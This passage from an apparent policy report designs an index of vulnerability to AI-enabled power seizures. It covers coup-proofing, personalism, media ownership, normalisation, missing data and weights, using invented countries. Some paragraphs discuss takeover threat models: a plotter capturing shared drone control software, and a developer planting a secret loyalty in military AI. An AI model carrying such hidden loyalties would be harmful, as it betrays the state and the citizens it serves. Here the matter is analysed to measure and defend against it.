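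- One records whether military spending fell below its average for the previous three years. Jin does not count cuts made within three years of the end of an interstate war, since peace could explain them.

Simply adding up the items would give a border guard the same weight as an independent force next to the palace. Jin uses an item response model instead, a method familiar from exams, where a hard question separates strong students from weak ones better than a question everybody gets right. The probability that a country has a given item is:

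Pr(Y = 1) = exp[α(Θ + β)] ÷ (1 + exp[α(Θ + β)])

Y is 1 if the item is present. Θ is the country's level of coup-proofing that year, which nobody can observe. β is the item's easiness. Items with a higher β appear more often at any given level of coup-proofing. α is the item's discrimination, or how sharply its probability rises as coup-proofing rises.

Take two invented items, each with an easiness of −1, and two countries with coup-proofing levels of 0 and 2:

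| | Country at 0 | Country at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item with discrimination of 2 | 12% | 88% |
| Item with discrimination of 0.5 | 38% | 62% |

The first item is about seven times as likely in the second country as in the first, so finding it is strong evidence of coup-proofing. The other item is less than twice as likely, so finding it is much weaker evidence. Discrimination therefore acts as a weight, which Jin estimates from the data rather than choosing himself. The model combines all 16 items into an estimate of Θ for each country and year, with a range around it.

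Among the security-force items, independent units and counterweights near the capital were the rarest and best distinguished between levels of coup-proofing. Militarised police were common even where coup-proofing was low. Oddly, a civilian defence minister was a weaker sign of coup-proofing than a civilian in a non-security post. The defence minister item also became more informative than the interior minister item when Jin dropped the three items on non-security posts, so weights estimated from data still depend on which items the researcher includes.

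Jin also requires every discrimination value to be positive, and this assumes that each item is evidence of more coup-proofing. The model could not show that a secret police force protects a president from his generals and also makes it easier for him to arrest judges.

### How Jin tests the measure

In one test, Jin compares his measure of coup-proofing with two related measures. It has a correlation of 0.54 with civilian control over the military and 0.09 with a leader's dominance over other elites. He concludes that coup-proofing is related to civilian control but distinct from it, and has little to do with a leader's power over other elites. This supports scoring the security forces and elite concentration as separate components.

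He then checks the measure against Powell and Thyne's record of coups. A one-unit increase in coup-proofing, about a quarter of the range in his data, was associated with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a coup attempt. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the fall was 2.8 points. The link with successful coups was weaker and was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for democracy and income.

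Even a strong link between the coup-proofing score and successful coups would not quite show that the score measures vulnerability. Jin uses every country-year, including those with no attempt, so his result shows how often successful coups happened, not how often attempts succeeded. A low score may also sometimes be a result of a coup rather than a cause, because successful plotters often appoint officers to the cabinet, which lowers the score.

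The sample covers 76 countries from 1965 to 2005, or 2,947 country-years. Jin leaves out long-term democracies because he considers them safe from coups and they seldom purge officers or create rival forces. He covers only about 60% of the period's non-democracies. Arden and most of the rich countries likely to automate their armies first would have no score. The builder could use Jin's items and method, but would need new data and could not assume that weights estimated partly from data on Pakistan and Guatemala also suit Norway.

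### Three forces under one control layer

De Bruin explains that counterbalancing works because guardsmen may lose their jobs if a coup succeeds, which gives them a reason to resist it. Drones have no such incentive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a human operator can control only one drone at a time, while military planners increasingly want swarms of connected weapons. The report cites accounts given to the UN Security Council of autonomous drones that tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. Holding a capital would be a much harder task.

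*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will want to replace human operators with AI, which is faster and may be cheaper. It also suggests that countries may want their adversaries to keep humans in control. If countries ever agreed to inspections, the inspectors' reports could be a useful source for the index.

Separate forces may also share a control layer, meaning the software that identifies users, passes on their orders and installs updates. Suppose Arden's army, gendarmerie and guard have 70%, 20% and 10% of its armed strength. They buy their drones from different manufacturers, but every drone takes its orders through the same software. The effective number of forces depends on what the builder counts:

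By chain of command: 1 ÷ (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1.85

By control layer: 1 ÷ 1² = 1

Counterbalancing requires a plotter to coordinate several commanders and overcome any forces that resist him. Shared software removes both obstacles. A plotter who captured software used by both the army and the gendarmerie would already control much of the equipment that could be used against him. He could ground the gendarmes' drones and use the army's, without having to persuade the gendarmes to join him or defeat them in battle.

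How much this matters depends on how far the forces are automated. Gendarmes with rifles and their own radios could still fight. It may be tempting to put people and machines into one formula, but the result would be misleading. If half of each force's strength depended on the shared software, the four groups would be the software's half and the remaining people in the army, gendarmerie and guard:

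1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.35² + 0.1² + 0.05²) = 2.6

Arden would look better protected than before, because the formula counts the shared software as one more rival force. The builder should keep the two effective numbers separate and publish the automated share next to them.

Automation could also make a coup harder. A small guard with its own autonomous defences might hold the palace against a much larger army. A shared control layer could require approval from two independent authorities before any armed system operates in the capital. A plotter could not get past this requirement by persuasion, as he might with a hesitant colonel. But the requirement would be only as strong as the software that enforces it, and it would be useless if the developer had given the system a secret loyalty.

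An army can depend less on its AI supplier if it can replace the supplier's models. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) combines this replaceability with human authority and state control in a single framework. But replaceability would also help an executive coup if the president's office could replace any model that refused its orders.

### Indicators for automated forces

De Bruin's data end before this problem arose, and none of Jin's 16 items covers it. The following indicators are proposals that nobody has yet tested:

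| Proposed indicator | Most exposed answer | Possible public evidence | What usually stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of control layers | Every force uses the same one | Tenders, contract awards, company announcements | Links between systems that look separate |
| Can each force disconnect from the others and keep fighting? | No | Technical requirements in tenders, reports on exercises | Results of failed tests |
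| How many independent people must approve the use of armed systems inside the country? | One | Laws, published doctrine, testimony to the legislature | Emergency overrides |
| Who can install updates? | One office or company can update every force | Maintenance contracts, audit reports | Who holds the passwords and signing keys |
| How much armed strength near the capital works without an operator who could refuse? | Most of it | Budgets, parades, photographs of deployments | Settings that allow operation without a human |

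Disputes between governments and suppliers can also provide evidence about control. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* cites news reports from March 2026 that the Pentagon's technology chief had clashed with Anthropic over autonomous warfare, and that the company had sued to block its blacklisting over restrictions on the use of its AI. A coder can learn from such a dispute that a supplier tried to limit what a government did with its models, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the supplier could enforce those limits on systems already in service.

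Where the evidence runs out, the builder should publish a range. Suppose Belmar's forces have the same shares as Arden's, and its tenders show that the army and gendarmerie use separate control layers but do not mention the guard. If the guard has its own, the effective number is 1.85. If it uses the army's, the two together have 80% of the armed strength:

1 ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47

Belmar's range is therefore 1.47 to 1.85. A country that publishes nothing about any of the three would have a range of 1 to 1.85, so keeping its contracts secret would not improve its worst-case figure.

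Until coders have tested these indicators, Arden's score of 20 for the exposure of its security forces should reflect only its human chains of command. The software result, an effective number of 1, should appear next to it. A reader who saw only the 20 would reasonably assume that Arden's gendarmes could stop its army.

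## Measuring personalism and elite concentration

Gendarmes are more likely to resist a president's seizure of power if ministers, party leaders or other powerful people back them. In some countries the president chose all of those people and can dismiss them at will. Personalism is the concentration of power in one leader at the expense of party, military and other elites. The elite concentration component measures personalism and how few private owners control a country's wealth, news and AI.

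### Dictators and their inner circles

Three political scientists, Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, recorded eight signs of personalism in dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, divide the signs into two groups of four:

- Party and civilian government: whether access to office depends on personal loyalty to the leader, whether the leader created a new party after seizing power, whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee, and whether that committee is missing or simply approves his decisions.
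- Security forces: whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus, whether he promotes loyal officers or forces out others, whether he has created a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or other force loyal to himself, and whether he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

Geddes had earlier put each dictatorship into a category, such as personalist, military or party-based, that stayed the same until the regime ended, even if the ruler slowly took over his party. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, gives each dictatorship a personalism score that can change every year. He combines the eight signs with an item response model, the kind Jin uses for coup-proofing. The score is statistically unrelated to the usual measures of how autocratic a country is, which is a good reason to measure personalism separately.

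Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that personalism rises quickly in a leader's first years and more slowly after about twenty years. New dictators also concentrate more on the security forces than on the party. The builder should therefore update this component every year, especially for countries with a new leader. The published data end before Xi Jinping came to power in China, so someone would have to code the later years.

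### Ruling parties in democracies

Democratic leaders seldom create private guards or imprison officers, so four of the eight signs would rarely apply to them. The clearest differences between democratic leaders are in their parties. *Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines a ruling party as personalist if it mainly serves to advance the leader's career and the leader controls it more than other senior figures do.

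Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, score leaders from 1991 to 2020 on ten items. Eight cover the leader's history before taking office:

- whether the leader created the party that backed them
- how long they had belonged to an established party
- whether they had held a national elected post, a national appointed post, a local elected post or a local appointed post with the party, each of which is a separate item
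- whether they had held a position inside the party itself
- whether they had ever held political office as an independent

The other two are expert ratings of how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government portrays the leader as having extraordinary qualities. The items that best separate more personalist leaders from less personalist ones are whether the leader created the party and the length of the leader's membership.

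In Venezuela, for example, Carlos Andrés Pérez, who governed with a long-established party, scores −1.34, while Hugo Chávez, who created his own, scores 2.55. Venezuela became a dictatorship under Chávez. Rafael Caldera, who also founded a party for his 1993 campaign, scores 1.30, but he handed over power after an election.

Frantz and colleagues tested whether personalist leaders are more likely to preside over democratic erosion, defined as a fall of at least 10% from the level of democracy the leader inherited. An increase of one standard deviation in personalism was associated with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the yearly chance of erosion. The effect looks smaller in the report's chart, where the chance rises from just over 1% at a personalism score of −1 to about 2.2% at a score of 1.

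In the raw data, leaders who had created their party were about three times as likely as others to preside over erosion (7.6% compared with 2.4%). Part of that gap arises because such leaders tend to win office in newer and weaker democracies. The size of the effect is uncertain because all the erosion in the data happened under 27 leaders.

It's also unclear how much of the effect reflects a country's vulnerability rather than its leader's willingness to erode democracy. Frantz and colleagues suggest three explanations. Senior figures in a personalist party have little experience of working together, so they struggle to resist the leader. The leader fills high offices with friends and relatives whose careers depend on him. Leaders who didn't rise through an established party may also be less committed to democracy. The weak party and loyal appointees make an attempt to erode democracy more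 likely to succeed, while a lack of commitment makes the leader more likely to try. The data measure how often erosion happened but don't count failed attempts, so they can't separate these effects.

### How far the measures agree

There are several other measures of personalism, and they often disagree. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six of them in autocracies:

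| Measure | What it covers | Overlap with other components |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation | Posts the ruler holds, relatives in office, freedom from party and military constraints | Some, with the security forces |
| Regime category | Geddes, Wright and Frantz's label for the whole regime | Hard to separate |
| Latent personalism | The eight signs listed above | Four signs concern the security forces |
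| Polity's executive constraints | Institutional limits on the chief executive | Nearly all, with executive constraints |
| V-Dem's presidentialism | Power concentrated in the executive | Most, with executive constraints |
| Veto players | Branches of government that can block a policy, and whether they agree | Large, with executive constraints |

V-Dem's presidentialism index combines expert ratings of the courts, the legislature, other oversight bodies and election management. It places most emphasis on legal constraints.

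The correlations between the six measures ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, and most were around 0.2. At 0.2, one measure accounts for only about 4% of the variation in another. Blattman and colleagues also compared eight ways of coding whether a country is an autocracy and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.92.

The contrast is a little unfair to the personalism measures. The autocracy codings cover all countries, including easy cases such as Sweden and North Korea, while the personalism measures must distinguish among autocracies. Blattman and colleagues also reduce each measure to a yes or no for their main analysis, which discards information.

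Still, the six measures differ on important cases such as Mao's China and Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. Even the two measures by Geddes, Wright and Frantz differ on Iran. All six classify Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist, with small differences over the dates.

The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusion. Blattman and colleagues tested whether personalist autocracies grow more slowly than autocracies with stronger institutions. They found that a country's income per person was about 1% lower in the first year after it became personalist when they measured personalism by power consolidation, but found no significant difference when they used latent personalism.

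The builder therefore can't pick any respected measure and assume the others would give similar results. Averaging all six would be no better, because it would mix a ruler's control over the party with the strength of the courts. It is better to choose items that match the definition of elite concentration, then check how many countries change rank under another measure.

### Counting each fact once

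V-Dem's presidentialism index would be convenient because it covers democracies as well as autocracies. But seven of its nine indicators are already in the executive constraints component, including all five on the courts and the constitution. Only the legislature's control of its own funds and the independence of election management would be new.

Suppose Belmar's president takes control of the courts, and its score for weakness of executive constraints rises from 40 to 60. If the four components count equally, the total should rise by 5 points:

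20 ÷ 4 = 5

If the builder used presidentialism to measure elite concentration, that component might rise from 40 to 55 because of the same event:

(20 + 15) ÷ 4 = 8.75

Belmar's total would rise by almost 9 points, although only one thing had changed.

A sign of latent personalism can raise one score and lower another. For example, a new presidential guard would raise the elite concentration score, but because it is also one of Jin's signs of coup-proofing, it would lower the score for a coup by army officers. The two effects could cancel out in the total, which would hide both.

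The simplest solution is to assign each item to only one component. The four signs about the security forces belong in the security-forces component, where the builder can count a new guard differently for each perpetrator. Ratings of courts and legislatures belong under executive constraints. That leaves the four party and civilian signs for elite concentration.

Removing items may not change the ranking much. When Frantz and colleagues dropped each of their ten items in turn, the new scores correlated above 0.95 with the originals. But dropping four of eight items is a much bigger change, so the builder should repeat the test on the data for dictatorships.

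A statistical alternative is to predict each country's personalism from its other component scores and keep only the part those scores don't predict. This would also remove real differences in personalism that correlate with weak courts, and adding a country to the index could change the scores of the others. Readers can also check a list of items much more easily than a statistical adjustment.

Two components can also be correlated without double counting. Frantz and colleagues find that when democracies increase digital repression, personalism tends to rise the following year, but they find no evidence of the reverse. If surveillance helps a leader dominate the party, the index should include both the surveillance and the dominance, because each removes a separate obstacle to a seizure of power.

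The four remaining questions could apply to democracies with small changes. For example, coders could ask whether the leader created the party that now supports the government, instead of whether the leader created a party after seizing power. Using the same questions everywhere would put dictators and prime ministers on the same scale. But nobody has tested the questions this way, and some answers may mean different things in a democracy, where a prime minister who controls party appointments may still lose the next election.

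### Owners of wealth, media and AI

Personalism measures mostly compare the leader's power with that of the party and the army, but private owners can matter as much. A rich family could pay for a plot, the owner of a television station could hide it from the public, and the owner of an AI company could supply the systems that replace soldiers and officials.

The share of wealth held by the richest 1% is easy to find but is a poor measure of the risk that a small group of wealthy people will seize power. In a country with ten million adults, the richest 1% contains 100,000 people, far too many to plot together. V-Dem's expert rating of how much political power depends on wealth would be a better substitute where data on individual owners are missing.

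For media, the Herfindahl index is more useful. It is the sum of the squared shares, and the effective number used earlier for AI suppliers and armed forces is 1 divided by it. If one owner has the whole market, the index is 1. If ten owners have equal shares, it is 0.1. Suppose that in both Arden and Belmar four owners have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the news audience:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

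The two countries look equally concentrated. But Belmar's four owners are rivals who eagerly report on each other's scandals, while Arden's two largest owners are brothers-in-law who run several businesses together. If the brothers-in-law would act together in a crisis, the builder should count them as one owner:

Arden: 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

Belmar: 0.30

Treating two owners as one raises the index by twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the alliance is doubtful, the builder can multiply that increase by a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 0.5 would give Arden an index of 0.42. Any such number is a guess, so publishing the full range of 0.30 to 0.54 would be better.

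This component should not count AI companies' shares of the state's AI, because the AI centralisation component already does. But the AI centralisation component should treat two of the state's AI suppliers as one if the same person owns both.

Ties between owners and the government need their own indicators, because market shares can't reveal them. When Silvio Berlusconi first became Italy's prime minister in 1994, he already controlled the country's three largest private television channels. His share of the audience didn't change on the day he took office, but the head of government now owned the channels. For media and AI companies alike, coders could look for four kinds of tie:

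- Public office: whether an owner or senior executive holds a government post or has recently left one.
- Party funding: how much of the governing party's campaign money comes from the owner.
- Contracts and licences: how much of the company's income the head of government could cut off alone.
- Family and shares: whether the leader or a close relative owns part of the company.

These ties can change quickly. Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump's side in the 2024 election. In early 2025 he became the public face of Trump's cost-cutting drive while his companies held large federal contracts. In June they fell out publicly, and Trump threatened to cancel those contracts. A coder would have reached different conclusions in March and July, so the builder should date every tie and list it next to the score.

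Democracies often publish donations, contracts and ministers' financial interests. In a dictatorship, the real owner of an asset may hide behind a relative or a foreign company, so the index builder may have to publish a very wide range for the estimate of elite concentration.

The component score can then combine the leader's control of the party and civilian government with the concentration of media ownership, giving each equal weight. In this example, each of the four signs of control is worth 25 points, and the Herfindahl index of media ownership is multiplied by 100. In Corvia, one owner has 60% of the news audience and four rivals have 10% each, so the Herfindahl index is 0.40.

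| | Signs of personalism | Personalism | Media ownership | Elite concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 1 of 4 | 25 | 54 | 40 |
| Belmar | 2 of 4 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Corvia | 4 of 4 | 100 | 40 | 70 |

Arden and Belmar get the same score for different reasons. Arden has two allied media owners, while Belmar's president has more control over his party.

### Whether concentration always makes a country more vulnerable

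Elite concentration makes a country more vulnerable to a seizure of power by its own leader. Ministers who owe their jobs to the president and business owners who depend on him for contracts are unlikely to stop him from closing parliament.

The effect on military coups is harder to predict. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda explain that a leader who takes power from his allies risks provoking them into a coup. If the coup fails, the allies' threats become less credible for a while, and the leader can take even more power. Blattman and colleagues cite Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, especially after the failed coup of 2016, as an example of highly concentrated rule. A leader's growing power may therefore lead to more coup attempts at first, but make them less likely to succeed once he controls the party and the officers.

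Divisions among elites can also help either side. Officers may see a quarrelling government as an opportunity to seize power, but a quarrelling elite is bad at restraining its leader. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report an argument by Geddes, Wright and Frantz that a dictator can bargain with each faction separately and make them compete for his favour. Russia's business magnates had television channels and enormous fortunes in 2000, but Vladimir Putin's government moved against Vladimir Gusinsky, Boris Berezovsky and Mikhail Khodorkovsky one at a time.

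This makes the rivalry in Belmar less reassuring, because four media owners who are unlikely to plot together may also fail to resist the president together. Arden's two allied owners could be a danger if they support their president, but a strong defence if they oppose him. The Herfindahl index is 0.54 in both cases, so the builder should also publish the leader's allies' share of the news audience. That share would be 70% if both allied owners supported him and zero if none of the four owners did.

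A higher elite concentration score should always count as greater vulnerability to a seizure of power by the head of state. It should probably also count as greater vulnerability to a seizure by AI company leaders, because if one of them secretly controlled the president's AI, the government would already be used to obeying one person. The separate result for military officers should leave this component out until there is better evidence on whether concentrated power helps or hinders them.

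## Putting the indicators on one scale

Both halves of the elite concentration score were easy to put on a scale from 0 to 100 because they have natural limits. A leader can show at most four signs, and an owner can hold at most 100% of the market. Many AI indicators have no upper limit, so the index builder has to choose how to convert them, and that choice can greatly change a country's score.

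### Four ways to convert an indicator

Suppose the builder records how much AI computing power each country's security agencies use, as a rough sign of how far they depend on AI. The unit is the H100-equivalent, or the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Corvia's agencies use 100, Belmar's 2,000 and Arden's 100,000. The main options, with x as the country's value, are:

| Method | Formula | What it preserves | What it destroys |
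|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | Relative size of the gaps between countries | Stability, since one new extreme value changes the other scores |
| Z-score | (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation | Relative size of the gaps, with the same spread for every indicator | Fixed end points, since scores depend on that year's average |
| Rank | Position in the order | The order, whatever the outliers | Size of the gaps |
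| Fixed anchors | (x − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor) | Relative size of the gaps, and comparisons over time | The guarantee that every score falls between 0 and 1 |

The first three methods give these results, with the ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| | Chips | Min-max | Z-score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvia | 100 | 0 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Belmar | 2,000 | 0.02 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| Arden | 100,000 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

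Belmar has 20 times as many chips as Corvia, but min-max scaling and z-scores give the two almost identical scores. Ranking puts Belmar halfway up the scale, and would still do so if it had 101 chips or 99,999.

The OECD handbook also describes dividing each country's value by the top-scoring country's, which is safe only when zero means "none". In its temperature example, a country at 35°C has 90% of the temperature of one at 39°C, but 93% when both are measured in Fahrenheit. Jin's estimates of coup-proofing also have an arbitrary zero, so the builder shouldn't divide them this way.

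### Skewed data and logarithms

Real AI data are about as lopsided as this example. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Min-max scaling would give the United States a score of 1, China about 0.14 and most other countries close to 0. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

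The main reason is that a few large companies, most of them American, buy so many of the chips. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in high-performance computing, but by May 2025 they had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. The concentration is still increasing. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' share of AI computing power rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

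Taking logarithms before scaling makes the middle of the range visible. In base 10, the logarithm of 100 is 2, that of 2,000 is 3.3 and that of 100,000 is 5. Belmar's score changes as follows:

Raw values: (2,000 − 100) ÷ (100,000 − 100) = 0.02

Logarithms: (3.3 − 2) ÷ (5 − 2) = 0.43

Each tenfold increase now covers a third of the scale. Corvia would gain as much from its next 900 chips as a country with 10,000 would from another 90,000.

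Taking the logarithm therefore assumes that each tenfold increase in chips makes a country more vulnerable by the same amount. That is plausible if the chips indicate how capable a model the agencies could train, because models have tended to improve fairly steadily as developers multiplied their computing power. It is a poor assumption if the chips indicate how many people AI could replace, because if one chip did the work of one clerk, 10,000 chips would replace ten times as many clerks as 1,000. In that case, the builder should divide the number of chips by the number of clerks the state employs and leave out the logarithm.

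Some builders use a statistical rule instead. *COIN Tool* (Saisana, Becker and colleagues, 2017), a spreadsheet guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, flags an indicator if its skewness is above 2 and its kurtosis is above 3.5. Skewness measures how lopsided the data are, and kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate them. For one to five outliers, the guide recommends winsorising, which lowers each outlier to the next-highest value that isn't an outlier. With AI computing power, this would erase the biggest difference in the data by putting the United States level with China, or both level with the country in third place.

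Countries with no chips at all cause another problem, because zero has no logarithm. One formula in the guide avoids this by subtracting the lowest value from every country's figure and adding 1 before taking the logarithm. For Belmar, this gives:

ln(1,901) ÷ ln(99,901) = 0.66

A technical adjustment has raised Belmar's score from 0.43 to 0.66, so the builder should publish the exact formula.

### The ends of the scale as hidden weights

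The lowest and highest values on a scale also affect how much an indicator counts. Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, illustrate this with carbon emissions. One emitter produces 3 tonnes and another 8, and the indicator has a weight of 0.25. If the scale runs from 3 tonnes to 8, the two are 100 points apart, which adds 25 points to the difference between their totals. If a perfect score requires zero emissions, the scale runs from 0 to 8 and they are only 62.5 points apart. The weight would have to rise to 0.4 to have the same effect:

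0.25 × 100 = 25

0.4 × 62.5 = 25

One extra unit of an indicator changes the total by the indicator's weight divided by the range of its scale. If a builder gives two indicators equal weights but sets the ceiling for one far too high, that indicator will have less influence on the total, and the weights won't show it.

One indicator in the European Union's Digital Economy and Society Index is the share of businesses that use AI. A country scores 100 if its share reaches the ceiling of 75%. Denmark had the highest share in the 2022 data, 24%, so it scored only 32. When Kelemen and colleagues lowered the ceiling to 39%, Denmark's score rose to 62 and it overtook Finland for first place in the whole index. The official weights stayed the same, but the lower ceiling made each percentage point of AI use count almost twice as much.

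Kelemen and colleagues suggest testing an index by rescaling every indicator so that the lowest observed value scores 0 and the highest scores 100. This is a good test, but I would not make it the permanent rule for an index of AI-enabled power seizures. Suppose weapons that work without an operator range from 0% to 3% of armed strength across countries. Rescaling would give the country at 3% a score of 100, as if machines had already replaced its soldiers. On a scale from 0% to 100%, it would score 3, and the indicator would have little influence on the ranking, which is reasonable until some army automates much more.

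### When the leader keeps growing

Min-max scaling also makes comparisons over time misleading. The world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI. Suppose the computing power of Arden's security agencies grows at that rate while Belmar and Corvia stand still. With logarithms and min-max scaling, Belmar's score out of 100 falls every year:

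| Year | Arden's chips | Belmar's chips | Belmar's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 43 |
| 1 | 330,000 | 2,000 | 37 |
| 2 | 1,089,000 | 2,000 | 32 |
| 3 | 3,593,700 | 2,000 | 29 |

Belmar now appears a third less exposed, although nothing there has changed. It may even be more exposed, if better software lets the same chips do more work.

Fixed anchors solve this problem. The OECD handbook describes one version that keeps the lowest and highest values from a base year, so Arden's score would soon pass 100. Another version uses the extremes from all years together, but every new high or low forces the builder to recalculate the old scores. It is better to choose a meaningful ceiling in advance, such as the level beyond which more AI would hardly make a seizure easier.

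For computing power, the ceiling might be the number of chips needed to replace everyone in the army and civil service. Suppose Belmar employs 500,000 such people. If a human brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, as estimated earlier, and an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵, replacing them all could take between 5,000 and 50 million chips. On a logarithmic scale with a floor of 100 chips, Belmar would score 77 with the lower ceiling and 23 with the higher one.

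No amount of computing power can yet be defended as the top of the scale, but most indicators of control have natural limits, such as one supplier holding every contract or one person being able to approve the use of armed systems alone. The builder should rely on these indicators where possible, and use computing power only as a rough guide to dependence when nothing better is available. If the value that sets the top or bottom of a scale has to change, the builder should recalculate the scores for every past year with the new value.

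### Missing and concealed data

Natural limits don't help when a government refuses to publish the number. The handbook distinguishes three kinds of missing data:

- Missing completely at random: the gap has nothing to do with the country, as when a clerk loses a file.
- Missing at random: the gap depends on something else the builder knows. Poor countries may publish less, for example, but among equally poor countries those with gaps are no more vulnerable than the rest.
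- Not missing at random: the gap depends on the missing value itself, as when a government hides how many of its armed drones work without operators because the answer is alarming.

Most methods for filling gaps in the data assume that nobody is hiding a value because of what it is. That assumption is probably false for military AI, and the handbook warns that no statistical test can check it.

China's computing power is a real case of poor visibility. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds, and left China out of a chart of planned AI clusters for lack of information. An index that did the same would be missing one of the two leading AI states, though the omission is sensible in a chart. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. In separate research, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between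 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. At the median estimate of 660,000, a count without smuggled chips would miss about a third of the country's total.

Suppose now that the security-forces component has four indicators. Belmar scores 30, 40 and 50 on three of them but keeps the fourth secret, the share of its armed strength that works without an operator. The builder could treat the gap in several ways:

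| Treatment | Value for the secret indicator | Component score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the indicator out | None | 120 ÷ 3 = 40 |
| Use the average of countries that publish | 20 | 140 ÷ 4 = 35 |
| Publish bounds | 0 to 100 | 30 to 55 |
| Apply a penalty | 80 | 200 ÷ 4 = 50 |

If the true value is 90, publishing it would give Belmar a score of 52.5. Secrecy lowers that score by 12.5 points if the builder leaves the indicator out, and by 17.5 if the builder fills in the average.

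Leaving an indicator out has the same effect as filling the gap with the country's own average on the other indicators, which is why Saisana and colleagues call it "shadow imputation". The CORDA pilot, in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, does this whenever a country lacks an indicator. For Belmar, leaving the indicator out means assuming that the secret value is 40.

More careful imputation predicts the missing value from similar countries. The OECD handbook recommends making several predictions rather than one, since the differences between them show some of the uncertainty. But the predictions can only be based on countries that publish the data, which probably have less to hide, so the predictions could all be too low even if they agree closely.

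Giving bounds is more honest than giving a single estimate, and the range is sometimes narrower than it first appears. If 660,000 smuggled chips are a third of China's total, China has about 1.3 million other chips. Adding Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggling puts the total between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. On a logarithmic scale where each tenfold increase is worth 20 points, those totals are only 5 points apart. The bounds for Belmar's secret indicator are much wider, and the builder still needs a single number to rank Belmar.

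With a penalty value of 80, any government whose true value is lower can improve its score by publishing. If those governments publish, most of those that stay silent will have values above 80, which makes the penalty more accurate. A penalty of 100 would remove any reward for hiding, but it would treat silence as proof of the worst possible value, and governments also have legitimate reasons to hide military details from foreign enemies.

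The penalty should apply only where a government seems to have the information and withholds it. A secrecy law or a refused request for information is good evidence of that. A poor country whose defence ministry publishes few statistics of any kind may never have collected the data, so imputation is fairer. In both cases the builder should record the reason for the gap and publish the bounds next to the score.

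Saisana and colleagues advise including a country only if it has data for at least 65% of the indicators in each component. Belmar passes with data for three out of four indicators. A country whose government hides more would be left out of the index, which may be what that government wants. The builder should list such a country with its range but no rank.

### Complete profiles for the three countries

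The earlier scores for Belmar and Corvia were placeholders that came from only a few indicators. The scores below replace them, using a fuller set of invented data and fixed anchors:

| | Type of country | AI centralisation | Weakness of executive constraints | Exposure of the security forces | Elite concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | Democracy with frontier AI | 90 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
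| Belmar | Middle power | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Corvia | Fragile state with little AI | 10 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Arden's scores are the same as before. Belmar's 50 for its security forces includes the penalty for secrecy, and without it the score would still be 40. Corvia's score for AI centralisation falls from 20 to 10 because AI turns out to do only a tenth of the state's critical work, although the president still controls all of it:

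0.1 × 100 = 10

Equal scores on two indicators don't necessarily represent equal danger. Belmar scores 50 for both AI centralisation and the security forces because it falls halfway between two anchors on each. The weights determine whether those scores count as equally dangerous.

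## Choosing the weights

Suppose the total is a weighted mean in which AI centralisation has a weight of w and the other three components share the rest equally. Those three average 23.3 in Arden, 56.7 in Belmar and 76.7 in Corvia, so the totals are:

Arden: 90w + 23.3(1 − w)

Belmar: 50w + 56.7(1 − w)

Corvia: 10w + 76.7(1 − w)

| Weight of AI centralisation | Arden | Belmar | Corvia | Most vulnerable |
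|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 55 | 60 | Corvia |
| 0.40 | 50 | 54 | 50 | Belmar |
| 0.50 | 57 | 53 | 43 | Arden |

Corvia ranks first if the weight is below 0.33, Belmar if it is between 0.33 and about 0.45, and Arden if it is higher. The builder could put any of the three first without changing the data.

Kovacic's *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, gives two meanings of a weight: how important a component is, and how much of one component makes up for another. A weighted mean always uses the second meaning. If AI centralisation has a weight of 0.4 and every other component has 0.2, a country can cancel a 10-point rise in AI centralisation by lowering its score for weak executive constraints by 20 points. Anyone choosing the weights should ask whether that exchange would leave the country just as vulnerable, which is harder to answer than whether AI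 is important.

### Equal weights

Using equal weights means assuming that ten points on any component are as dangerous as ten points on any other. The CORDA pilot, Pina and Vasilescu's index and Mushkani's index all give their main groups equal weights. Equal weights are easy to explain, and they make it harder to accuse the builder of choosing weights to punish a particular country.

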